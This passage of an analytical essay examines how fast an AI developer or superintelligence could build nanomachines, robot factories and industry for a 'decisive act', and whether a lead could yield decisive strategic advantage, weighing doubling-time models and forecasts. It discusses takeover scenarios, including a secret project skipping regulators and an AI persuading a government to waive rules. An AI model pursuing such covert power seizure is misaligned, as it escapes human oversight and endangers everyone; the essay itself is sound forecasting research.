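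Their historical example is the Human Genome Project, which people expected to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with improved methods and equipment. This is good evidence that clever people can remove a bottleneck, but weaker evidence that they can do so immediately, since the project still took thirteen years and the fast methods arrived near the end. An AI might have found those methods sooner, but somebody would still have had to build the equipment.

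Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that people adapt their methods to how serious a failure would be. Programmers release software that doesn't quite work and then repair it. Engineers who build space probes can't do that, so they check everything before launch and include instruments they can control from Earth. A superintelligence with few chances to experiment would presumably work more like the probe engineers.

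They also suggest skipping a test by building a device that works whatever the test would have shown. They cite GPS satellites that had one clock setting that corrected for relativity and one that did not. This works well for one uncertain fact. But ten independent facts with two possibilities each give 1,024 combinations, and a device that handles all of them may be harder to build than the tests would be to run. The method is still useful if the uncertain facts affect separate parts of the machine.

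An AI could also shorten some of the dullest steps. It could schedule thousands of deliveries, choose parts that suppliers have in stock, and watch through cameras as technicians connect wires. The commenter thought that miswired pins alone could delay a project by months, even if the design was perfect. An AI monitoring the work would probably catch most such mistakes as people made them.

Other steps take almost as long however much thinking goes into them. Chemistry determines how fast an adhesive cures, and living cells need time to grow. Heavy machinery may spend weeks at sea. An AI could choose a faster adhesive or a nearer supplier, but it would still have to accept some of these delays.

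Wear tests are especially hard to shorten. To learn whether a bearing will last five years, engineers can run it for five years, or they can run it at a higher temperature and under a heavier load for a few weeks and estimate its normal life from the result. That estimate depends on how heat and load affect that kind of wear, which engineers have to measure first if the material is new.

*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) gives two ordinary examples. An AI might design promising drug candidates in hours, but making them and testing them in mice and people would take years. An AI can also help improve a wing, but a manufacturer still has to build prototypes, run thousands of hours of physical tests and convince the regulator. A developer planning a secret decisive act would avoid part of this delay by not seeking regulatory approval. But skipping tests would be riskier, because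 its machines would have to work at the first real attempt, harm no one nearby and keep working for years.

### Simulation and experiment

If an AI could simulate its machine perfectly, it could do all the redesigning before anyone built anything. Engineers already do much of their testing in simulation for large machines made from familiar materials. Nanomachines are harder to simulate. Physicists know the laws that govern atoms very well, but exact calculations with those laws quickly become impossible as the number of atoms grows.

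Describing the quantum state of N electrons on a grid with K points along each dimension of space takes about K³ᴺ numbers. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. With only ten points along each dimension, describing their state takes about 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Chemists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, tracks the density of electrons in each region of space instead of the full quantum state. It gives fairly accurate results for many molecules in a tiny fraction of the time. But its errors can be larger than the small energy differences that decide whether a reaction happens, so chemists still check important results in the laboratory. According to *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a 2023 essay by a computational physicist, high-quality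 calculations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. One reader of the essay noted that an AI could easily wait that long. A few weeks of computing would also be much quicker than another 24-week round of building.

Better simulation algorithms would help, and AI systems are already improving them. An AI also would not have to simulate a whole machine atom by atom. Chip designers study the physics of a single transistor in detail, then treat it as a simple component when they combine millions of them. Similarly, an experienced engineer's new circuit board often works the first time because other people have already measured how every part behaves. Nobody has a comparable catalogue of parts for nanomachines. The first project would have to create one, so it would need to run many of its experiments early, before it had a working machine.

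Yudkowsky recalls similar doubts from 2008, when people told him that even a superintelligence might never predict how proteins fold. He thought then that this was the hardest step on the way to nanotechnology. AlphaFold 2, an AI system far short of AGI, later made such predictions for proteins in general. He also argues that a designer has an easier task than a scientist, because a designer can use only the few structures whose behaviour is easy to predict.

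I can't find a good answer for the critics to that last point, but AlphaFold is a mixed example. It learned from a large database of protein structures that researchers had measured over decades, and it shows that an AI can get round an impossible calculation when enough measurements exist. The critics reply that for new kinds of nanomachine, the published results come from different laboratories with different equipment, and many possible accounts of the physics fit them equally well. A superintelligence could list those accounts and pick the experiment that best distinguishes between them, but somebody would then have to do the experiment.

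### Molecular nanotechnology as a shortcut

The method in Yudkowsky's example, mixing mail-ordered proteins in a beaker, would avoid most of the industrial chain. The goal is molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things by placing individual molecules or atoms. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, also from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, he and Soares argue that biology has already done something similar. Algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that copy themselves in less than a day. Inside them, ribosomes build whatever protein their instructions specify.

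Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could use ribosomes to make proteins that serve as tools, then use those tools to make smaller, more precise ones from stronger materials. They think this looks "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and do not expect the testing to take very long. They present this as their best guess, and the takeover story in their book does not depend on it.

If they are right, most of the delays in the critical-path example disappear. Algae reproduce without manufactured components. Once one machine could likewise copy itself from common materials, the project would need no supply chain to make more, and the remaining time would depend on how fast the copies multiplied.

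anonymousaisafety agreed that this would be elegant, but replied that "we still need to build that very first" machine. One way is to use a molecular assembler, which nobody has, so the project would have to build that first. Another is to work through biology, where long DNA sequences are difficult to produce and industrial processes can take weeks. The commenter recalled that Pfizer had aimed to cut the time for a batch of its COVID-19 vaccine from 15 weeks to 8. A batch of medicine must pass checks that a laboratory sample can skip, so this comparison is probably too pessimistic about a first experiment. The last possibility is a chemical recipe, which might need clean rooms and vacuum chambers, and perhaps a series of intermediate products that each need their own equipment.

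Besides copying itself, a machine built for a decisive act must recognise its targets, leave everything else alone and obey instructions from a distance, none of which algae do. Existing organisms would give the AI a working system for growth, but adding communication and control to it would be another research project.

Until recently, the critics could also say that the more ambitious kind of nanotechnology existed only on paper. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* describes the Nanofactory Collaboration, which the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. They planned first to show they could build diamond-like structures by mechanical placement, then to assemble complex molecules under programmed control, and then to do this on a large scale. They expected to finish these stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. When the essay appeared, every publication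 the group listed was theoretical, though the group had received much less money than it wanted.

Experiments have since begun to catch up. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), researchers at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, describe using specially designed molecules as tools to add carbon atoms and remove silicon atoms at chosen positions on a silicon crystal. Freitas and Merkle co-authored the company's main papers on the technique. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* explains that the old dispute was about whether mechanical positioning could reliably control chemical reactions outside the watery conditions of living cells. The new experiments begin to show that this is possible.

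This work is weaker evidence about speed. Future Timeline (2026) reports that it was done at 4 kelvin (−269°C) under tightly controlled laboratory conditions, and that one co-author had been working on the theory for more than 22 years. Two decades of work by a small group is a poor guide to what a million AIs could do. Still, the breakthrough required new molecular tools, a new way of using a microscope, and better theory. Nothing the company has described can copy itself.

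In a comment below the 2023 essay, a reader who takes the shortcut seriously guessed that a million superintelligences would have about a 50% chance of developing very powerful self-copying nanotechnology within a few years, but admitted making the number up. The essay's author thought that experiments would hold the AIs back, because they would have to either work at the pace of human laboratory staff or wait for people to build an automated laboratory. The reader answered that people would only need to do the manual work, and that building such a laboratory might take less than a year, or perhaps a couple of years. But this answer assumed that the AIs had an obedient nation to help them, and the reader conceded that a secret project would be harder. A company acting alone has no nation to command and would probably have to keep its project secret.

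*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a population of superhuman AIs would probably have molecular nanotechnology, or something equally dramatic, after a year or two. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that AIs will improve very quickly once they automate AI research, but objects that people rarely work out how hard the resulting technologies are to build. It proposes that researchers choose one technology, specify how many AIs there are, how fast they run and what equipment they control, and then estimate how long development would take. If AIs no better than top human experts could develop nanotechnology within a few years, smarter ones could too. If they could not, a superintelligence might still find a route that experts had missed.

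A route through a few ordinary biology laboratories would help a lone developer because it would be quick and hard for outsiders to notice, but its safety would be very hard to check. anonymousaisafety had imagined engineers who could understand the plans for each machine before they built it, and thought it a bad idea to make simple self-copying machines that could grow into whatever an AGI decided. If a developer insisted on understanding each stage before starting the next, the work would again have to wait for human thinking.

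## How fast an automated industry could grow

A developer that wants to find and disable every dangerous AI project in the world will probably need many machines, not just a working prototype, and factories to make them. If machines can do all the work in those factories, including making more machines, output can grow exponentially. The build-up time B then depends heavily on the *doubling time*, which is how long it takes for the number of robots or factories, or their output, to double. Estimates of the doubling time vary mainly with the amount of human labor assumed.

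### Factories run by people

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for Epoch AI, studies how quickly people could build robots if robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual jobs. It assumes that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run everything, and it mostly sets aside robots that build other robots. A project with a superintelligence would do better, so the paper's figures are a cautious starting point.

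The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. For a better guide to how industry responds to a sudden rise in demand, Denain and Rivière looked at wartime production. American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War pushed up demand, and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. Growth in Soviet tank output rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold a year. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. A similar rise would give established kinds of robot, such as industrial arms and drones, a doubling time of 10 to 16 months.

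Output can't grow much faster than it already does until new factories open. With unlimited money, building a factory in China might take 6 to 9 months. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, although workers can refit an American car plant in 6 to 10 months.

The scarcest parts in humanoid robots are precision reducers, the gearboxes that lower a motor's speed to increase its turning force at the joints. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers each year, and a humanoid needs about six, so current supply would be enough for roughly 500,000 humanoids a year if no reducers went to other buyers. Suppliers can expand because making reducers, unlike making chips, doesn't require clean rooms. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be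 making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible.

Those figures are worldwide totals. To make 10 million humanoids a year, manufacturers would need about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 people to build them and at least another 40,000 to run them. A single developer would struggle to pay for an effort of that size and would find it even harder to hide.

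One participant in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a discussion in Asterisk magazine, expects a slower build-up. The participant thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a fully capable prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots, and compares this to Waymo, which has self-driving cars that basically work but still needs years to put them everywhere. However, Waymo has to win over regulators and customers city by city, and a developer in a hurry might skip both.

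### AI managers and human hands

A superintelligence could speed up industry before it had any robots by directing human workers. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, calls this AI-directed human labour. Workers would wear phones or similar sensors so that an AI could watch their work and advise them in real time. The AI would also reorganise whole factories and coordinate people on complicated projects.

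Davidson and Hadshar estimate a one-time gain in physical output of about ten times by multiplying three rough factors. If AI brought ordinary workers up to the level of the best, output might double. Better-run firms might produce three times as much, since top firms are about three times as productive as the average. Output would double again if office workers moved into manual jobs after AI took over their old ones.

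The last factor looks doubtful for the world as a whole, where manual workers already far outnumber office workers. Without it, the gain is about sixfold. Even a sixfold gain is a lot to expect from management alone, because a factory that makes six times as much also needs more electricity and materials, and probably more machines. Davidson and Hadshar allow for some of this by assuming that AI can't quickly improve a firm's equipment.

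AI-directed labour appeals to a lone developer because it can start at once, but it also brings thousands of people into the project, each carrying a camera.

### Capital divided by yearly output

Once robots replace the workers, growth depends on how quickly factories and machines can make more factories and machines. If a plant's buildings and equipment are worth K, and it adds V of value a year in the form of new buildings and equipment, it will have copied itself after about

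**T = K / V** years.

A $1 billion factory that adds $0.5 billion a year needs two years. (A table in the Forethought note prints the fraction upside down, but its worked examples use it correctly.)

For American manufacturing in 2022, the note gives a V of $2.6 trillion and a K of $5.4 trillion, which makes T about two years. The note prints billions, but this must be a slip, because construction firms alone held $458 billion of fixed assets that year, according to official data in CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2022) put the stock for the whole country at about $87 trillion.

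The formula is approximate. New machines can start work before the whole stock has doubled, which shortens the doubling time to 0.69 × K/V, or 1.4 years, if growth compounds continuously. Machines also wear out, and if 8% of the stock needed replacing each year, the doubling time would rise to about 1.7 years.

American manufacturing doesn't double every two years today because most of its output is not factory equipment and new factories would have no staff. Full automation would remove the staff shortage, and the owners could then choose to make mostly machines. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could also cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. After allowing for the time it takes to build complex factories and for labour costs that the ratio leaves out, they estimate a doubling time of roughly one year or less.

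Davidson and Hadshar check their estimate of about a year against the price of a robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A humanoid robot that worked day and night, at twice the average worker's pace, might do $240,000 worth of work a year. It costs about $100,000 to make, so it would pay for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar calculation and also gets less than six months. Doubling the robot population would take longer than this, because the price of a robot covers only a small share of the factory that made it, and doubling in five months would require building new factories within weeks. After including these costs and some savings from cheap AI labour, Davidson and Hadshar again get about a year. They put less weight on this method, and elsewhere in the same appendix they say "a few years".

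### Following the whole supply chain

Factories also need mines, power stations and builders, which the manufacturing figures leave out. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, includes them in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He combines the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, with data on the equipment and buildings each industry holds. The latest detailed tables cover 402 industries in 2017. Binder assumes that AI and robots do all the work but that production methods otherwise stay as they were that year.

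The calculation is easiest to follow for an imaginary economy that makes only one good. For each dollar of yearly output, it uses up *a* dollars of inputs, spends *d* dollars on replacing worn-out capital, and needs a stock of *b* dollars of capital. If nobody consumes anything, all the rest becomes new capital, and the economy grows at the rate

**g = (1 − a − d) / b**

with a doubling time of 0.69/g. If a is 0.5, d is 0.1 and b is 0.6, then g is 0.67 a year and the economy doubles in just over a year.

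Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, solves the many-industry version of this equation to find the mix of industries that grows fastest. That mix is unusual by present standards, with machinery at 17% of output instead of about 1%, and construction at nearly 20%. The results below are for factories that run around the clock, with realistic pauses for maintenance. Each row includes the costs from the rows above it.

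| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

No single cost changes the picture completely. People's consumption matters most, but a developer in a race might allow very little of it.

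The agreement with Forethought is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two estimates are more like a rough and a careful version of one calculation than two independent ones. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder, among others, for suggesting the method of dividing capital by output, and both estimates rely on American government data about capital.

Chips are the most disputed part. A commenter on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that advanced chip factories could hold back everything else because they are extremely complex and slow to build. Binder replies that chips are a small fraction of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could make up for long delays by expanding chip production early. The commenter thinks chips might still become the limit by the fourth doubling, if not the first. Binder concedes that his tables could hide such a bottleneck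 inside a larger industry. A chip bottleneck matters more to a lone developer than to a whole country, because few suppliers make advanced chips and the developer can't simply decide to expand them.

### The first doubling is the slowest

An economy that doubles every year is very different from today's, which mostly makes consumer goods and services. Binder estimates that the first doubling of total output would take several years, even if AGI arrived today and investors rushed to build robots.

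The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change industry by industry, with people's consumption held at its present level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the country makes so little of either compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity output grows much more slowly, because power stations need a great deal of capital and everything else needs power. With today's working hours, energy output takes about four years to double. Running everything around the clock cuts this to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays bring it back to about four. The second doubling takes roughly half as long as the first.

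Electricity supply grows slowly, which also counts against a quick tenfold gain from AI-directed labour. Better management can reduce waste and put idle machines to use, but a much larger industry would still need more power stations.

Binder also gives a simpler model that is closer to the position of a single company. Investors put a fixed share of national output into an automated sector each year, and that sector reinvests everything it makes. If the share is 13%, about what the United States now spends on physical capital, the automated sector matches the existing economy in about five years, compared with about twelve if the share is 0.1%. Because growth compounds, investing 130 times less delays this by only about seven years.

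A share of 0.1% is roughly $30 billion a year, which the richest AI companies could perhaps afford. But twelve years is far longer than any lead in AI that Yudkowsky expects.

### Whether growth would stay slow

All these doubling times assume today's technology, which very capable AIs would probably improve. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers the effect of merely choosing better methods from those that already exist or once existed. A factory without people needs no offices or canteens. When labour is cheap and capital grows quickly, owners also have reason to build simpler machines that wear out sooner, and even to bring back production methods from 1947 that used more workers and less equipment. With these changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months.

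New technology could shorten the doubling time further. Products usually get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. Based on other industries, Davidson and Hadshar guess that the number of robots will double between one and five times before their cost halves, which would double the growth rate. If this continues, they think the doubling time could eventually fall to weeks or days. As evidence that this is physically possible, they point to rats, whose numbers can double in about six weeks, and fruit flies, which need only days. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same comparison but adds that fruit flies, unlike industry, aren't constrained by property rights.

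For example, a developer that holds 1% of today's industrial base and reinvests everything has to multiply its holdings by 100 to equal the whole of today's base, which takes about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100). In American manufacturing alone, 1% would be about $54 billion of buildings and equipment. The first doubling takes a year in every row of this table.

| Doubling time | Years to reach 2% | Years to reach 10% | Years to reach 100% |
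|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at one year | 1.0 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Halves after every 5 doublings | 1.0 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Halves after every 3 doublings | 1.0 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Halves after every doubling | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

In the first three cases, the developer has only about 8% of today's industrial base after three years. In the last case, it has only 4% after eighteen months but more than 100% after two years. Davidson and Hadshar consider all these rates of improvement plausible, so we can infer little from a slow first year about how long the build-up will take.

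The example probably overstates the developer's starting position, because nobody can own 1% of every industry. For example, a hundredth of a chip factory couldn't make chips. The developer would have to buy much of what it needed, and its suppliers could raise their prices or refuse to sell.

Delays in construction also make the fastest growth harder to reach than the table implies. Suppose that machines would grow at a rate *r* if each began work as soon as another machine had made it, but that each actually takes a time *τ* to install. The real growth rate g then satisfies

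**g = r × e^(−gτ)**

With r at 0.8 a year and a delay of six months, the doubling time is 14 months, compared with 10 months if there were no delay. If the machines were ten times as productive, r would be 8, and the doubling time would be one month without the delay and three and a half months with it. Growth with the delay would therefore be only about four times as fast as before. An industry that doubles every week has to make new factories cheaply and install them within days. Steel and concrete factories probably could not manage this, but small self-copying machines might, which is one reason molecular nanotechnology matters so much to the dispute.

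Some people expect fast growth from the start. One participant in an online discussion about converting car factories guessed that the world would be making a billion humanoid robots a year within about a year of superintelligence. The participant expected the AI to need perhaps a week to plan how to refit existing factories to make a million robots a year, and people to need six months to carry out the plan. The participant argued that SpaceX already seems to move about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin, and that a superintelligence should outdo any human manager by at least as much.

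The guess included some admitted hand-waving, and it requires very fast growth. Going from 16,000 robots a year to a billion takes 16 doublings, which means one every 23 days to get there within a year. At that scale, humanoids of the present design would need 2,000 times as many planetary reducers as the world now makes. A superintelligence would surely find a design that needed fewer, but it would have to do the same for motors, batteries and everything else in short supply. The guess also assumed that the government had waived its rules, perhaps because the AI had persuaded it to, and a developer with that much government help would no longer be acting alone.

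"Slow" in the argument from slow construction therefore means months to years at first, and growth may not stay slow after that.

### How much a decisive act needs

A developer doesn't have to match the world's industry in order to stop a few dozen AI projects. It has to get from the machines it can start with, N₀, to the number the act requires, N. If F is the time until its first production line works, and the doubling time T stays constant, the build-up time is roughly

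**B = F + T × log₂(N / N₀)**

A project that needs a hundred times its starting stock must double that stock 6.6 times, as in the 1% example. One that needs four times its starting stock must double it only twice, and an act that a single production run could supply requires no doubling.

Nobody can say how large N is, because nobody has specified the act. Familiar kinds of weapons could be built quickly. Ukraine's makers of small attack drones grew from little more than workshops to producing over two million a year, and Denain and Rivière think the world could be making 100 to 200 million drones of all kinds a year by the end of 2030. But people could rebuild after a drone strike. If the act also has to keep every AI project closed for years, the developer needs machines to watch and guard a great many sites, and N may be very large.

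Faster doubling does not reduce F. Suppose a developer needs a year of trials to get its first machine working and eight months to refit a factory, and then has to double its output three times. At one doubling a year, the build-up takes four years and eight months. At one doubling a month, it still takes almost two years, and most of that time passes before the developer has anything to copy. A three-month lead is too short at either speed. A two-year lead could be barely long enough at the faster speed, provided the developer had already finished its safety work and nobody stopped it.

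## Whether a slow build-up still lets one actor pull ahead

A leading developer can stay ahead in machines even if its build-up takes longer than its lead in AI lasts. When a rival catches up in AI, it still has no factories and has to begin the construction that the leader began months earlier. If both then grow along the same path, the leader keeps its head start. But there is a period when the rival has an equally capable AI and the leader's machines are not ready. That defeats the leader's plan if the rival's AI can cause a catastrophe without a build-up of its own. Otherwise, the outcome depends on how far ahead in machines the leader stays.

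### Lead divided by doubling time

Suppose two actors start with equal stocks of machines and have the same doubling time T. If one of them begins a time L before the other, the ratio of its stock to the other's is

**2^(L/T)**

If the number of machines doubles every year, an actor with a six-month lead has about 1.4 times as many as its nearest rival. With a two-year lead it has four times as many, an advantage Binder mentions as a source of military power. If the machines double faster, the same lead produces a much larger advantage.

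| Lead | Doubling every year | Doubling every six months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 64 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | 4 times | 4,096 times |
| 2 years | 4 times | 16 times | 17 million times |

Growth would hit physical limits long before reaching the largest of these figures. The first column fits a slow build-up, and the lead it shows doesn't look decisive. With 1.4 times a rival's machines, a developer could hardly expect to close that rival's data centres by force and keep them closed, let alone everybody else's. Waiting doesn't help, because the ratio stays the same as long as both keep doubling at the same rate.

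Starting size matters too. If a company begins with a hundredth as many machines as a state, it needs a head start of 6.6 doubling times to have as many machines as the state when the state starts to grow.

### When growth speeds up

The ratio of the leader's capacity to its rival's stays fixed only while the doubling time does. If new technology keeps shortening the doubling time, a six-month lead contains more and more doublings, so the ratio grows even though the lead is still six months.

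Tom Davidson applies this idea to whole countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He expects growth to accelerate once an economy can build its own workers, though he notes that most economists expect no significant acceleration. His illustration uses an equation in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

**Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)**

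Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. If k is 0.1, with time in years, and two economies start with outputs of 2 and 1, then after four years they produce 10 and 1.7, so the larger one's advantage has grown from twofold to sixfold. After 4.9 years they produce 100 and 2. At five years the larger economy's output would be infinite, so the equation can describe only the period before growth reaches the limits of technology.

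The equation also applies to two equal economies that start at different times. If the follower repeats the leader's path after a delay L, and s is the time left until the leader's output would become infinite, the leader's output is 1 + L/s times the follower's. With a six-month lead, this ratio is 1.25 when two years remain, 2 when six months remain, and 14 when two weeks remain. A small gap after several years of building is therefore poor evidence that the gap will stay small.

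### Outgrowing the rest of the world

If countries neither traded with nor copied one another, and growth accelerated in this way, the largest economy would eventually produce nearly everything. It would then have a decisive strategic advantage without having attacked anyone. Davidson considers several reasons why this might not happen.

Countries that trade with each other grow together, so the unit that matters is the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with the rest of the world while the other countries kept trading among themselves, they would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that the leader needs more than half of world output before it can leave the others behind. He thinks a lead in AI might take the United States past that threshold. His reason is that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold in the Industrial Revolution,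 and a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70%. (A 25% share cannot rise eightfold, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of American to foreign output, from 1:3 to 8:3, would give a share of 73%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

No country makes everything it needs, however. Advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries, including ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest circuits. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could also threaten to stop trading to get better terms, or withdraw from trade gradually. He considers the lost output a minor setback, because a fast-growing economy would soon make it up.

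This reply is much weaker if growth is slow. If output falls to a third of its previous level, recovering takes 1.6 doublings, which means eleven days if output doubles every week but nineteen months if it doubles every year. Countries that kept trading with each other would also probably lose less than the one that left.

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is technological diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventor to others. Followers can copy what a leader has to discover, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, even a graph of its performance helped others reproduce the model. Rivals can also train their own models on the output of an AI that a company sells, or buy a robot and take it apart.

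The leading country's companies would want to sell abroad. Suppose American companies have superintelligent AI but most of the world's factories and manual workers are elsewhere. The most profitable use of the AI may be to tell German workers how to make robots in German factories. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would then be in Germany. Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States for this reason, even if the United States is far ahead in AI. The US government could forbid such sales, but the companies would lose a lot of revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors.

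A bloc might also hesitate because of the precedent. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Anyone who foresees this has a reason not to start. Davidson doubts that this concern would stop a single country, whose government can prevent half the country from splitting off, or a bloc held together by a shared ideology.

He tentatively concludes that a country or bloc with over half of world output could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks the most likely case is a group of American allies extending today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian states. A small group that had seized power in one country might also try. He leaves out the possibility that other countries would intervene by force.

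The advantage might not last, since the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and the others would catch up. Davidson suggests the leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming energy and materials in space while it was still ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest would have little to fear from a rival's factories on Earth.

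### Whether copying can keep up

Davidson's evidence on diffusion comes mostly from whole economies, and an AI project may keep its secrets better than an economy does. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that ordinary copying would be too slow to hold a leader back. He assumed that AI would change the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. A lead of three years would give the same advantage if change were 10 times faster, and a lead of about four months would be enough if it were 100 times faster.

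One project could pull ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined, because it could use its own secret discoveries as well as everyone's public ones. Leaks and spies would spread some of these secrets. But Kokotajlo expected technology to advance many times faster than it does now, and leaks and spying to speed up only a little, because they would still involve people and institutions. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make a bomb. Investors or a government could support the project in the meantime, so it would not have to sell its technology. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that one project would become able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

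A few months later, Kokotajlo found a serious mistake in his argument. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project is 100 ideas ahead of a rival that gains 100 ideas a year, which gives it a one-year lead. If public research then becomes ten times as fast, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, and a lead of 100 ideas lasts about five weeks. He gives the analogy of two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they remain three seconds apart. If a strong wind from behind provides most of the acceleration for both, the gap in seconds shrinks.

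He therefore withdrew the original argument, although he still thinks a lead of a few months to three years would be enough if a project could keep it. He suggests that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start might keep such a lead. So secrecy protects a leader mainly when the leader makes a large share of the discoveries itself. If most progress is public, faster progress erodes its lead.

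Slow construction further weakens the argument that one actor could pull ahead, because that argument relies on technology advancing faster than spies can steal it. If secrets leak at a human pace, a four-year build-up gives spies sixteen times as long as a three-month one. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, which Kokotajlo attributes to economies being leakier than AI projects. But a build-up involving suppliers, builders and factory staff is more like an economy than an AI laboratory.

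On the other hand, a follower that steals every design still has to build its own factories. If construction is slow, the follower has more time to learn what the leader is doing, but it also takes longer to use what it learns.

### What slow investment changes in RAND's model

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models how these forces work against each other. The model tracks the gaps between a leading bloc and a following one in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and their AI hardware (chips, data centres and energy). Some versions add a gap in ordinary capital. Together these gaps determine how much richer the leader is. The leader has a "decisive economic advantage" if feedback keeps widening the gaps until no policy open to the follower can restore the balance.

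When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start is over, two equations decide what happens:

**yearly change in x = λ₁x + βz**

**yearly change in z = ρx + λ₂z**

Here x is the gap in AI quality and z is the gap in deployment, both as logarithms. λ₁ and λ₂ describe how each gap would change by itself, and copying makes them negative. β is how much a bloc's AI improves from wide use, and ρ is how strongly better AI leads to wider use. The gaps close only if λ₁ + λ₂ is negative and λ₁λ₂ is greater than βρ.

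For example, suppose copying alone would halve each gap in five years. Then λ₁ and λ₂ are both about −0.14, and λ₁λ₂ is about 0.02. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01 and the gaps close. If both are 0.2, βρ is 0.04 and the gaps widen, even though copying is just as fast. The gaps also widen whenever λ₁ is positive, which means that better AI speeds up the development of still better AI by enough to outweigh copying.

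Ordinary capital appears in neither equation. Slow investment delays the leader in turning its better AI into higher income, but it does not change the feedback between technology and deployment. Sytsma concludes that slow capital accumulation can delay divergence but "cannot stabilize an inherently unstable technology-deployment loop". This is the most direct challenge to the inference from "slow" to "not decisive", because the leader can become harder to catch even while factories grow slowly.

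A shortage of AI hardware works differently in the model because it limits deployment itself. This tends to stabilise the competition, unless the leader spends its extra income on hardware and gets past the limit sooner than the follower. The argument from slow construction arguably involves both kinds of delay. An AI that has to wait for robots before it can do physical work has not been widely deployed, however good it is. But AI can already do office work and research without robots, and the feedback from those uses could continue while factories are built.

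To see how often each outcome occurs, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of a 20-year period, drawing most parameters uniformly at random from wide ranges. The leader received an outside advantage that lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. Capital adjusted quickly in half of the simulations and slowly in the other half.

| Head start | Gaps close, fast capital | Gaps close, slow capital | 100-fold income gap, fast capital | 100-fold income gap, slow capital |
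|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

In the remaining runs the gaps widened slowly, and by year 20 the leader was on average only about 30% richer. Slow capital made extreme dominance less common at every length of head start, but it hardly changed how often the two blocs converged. A longer head start made dominance more extreme but didn't make convergence rarer.

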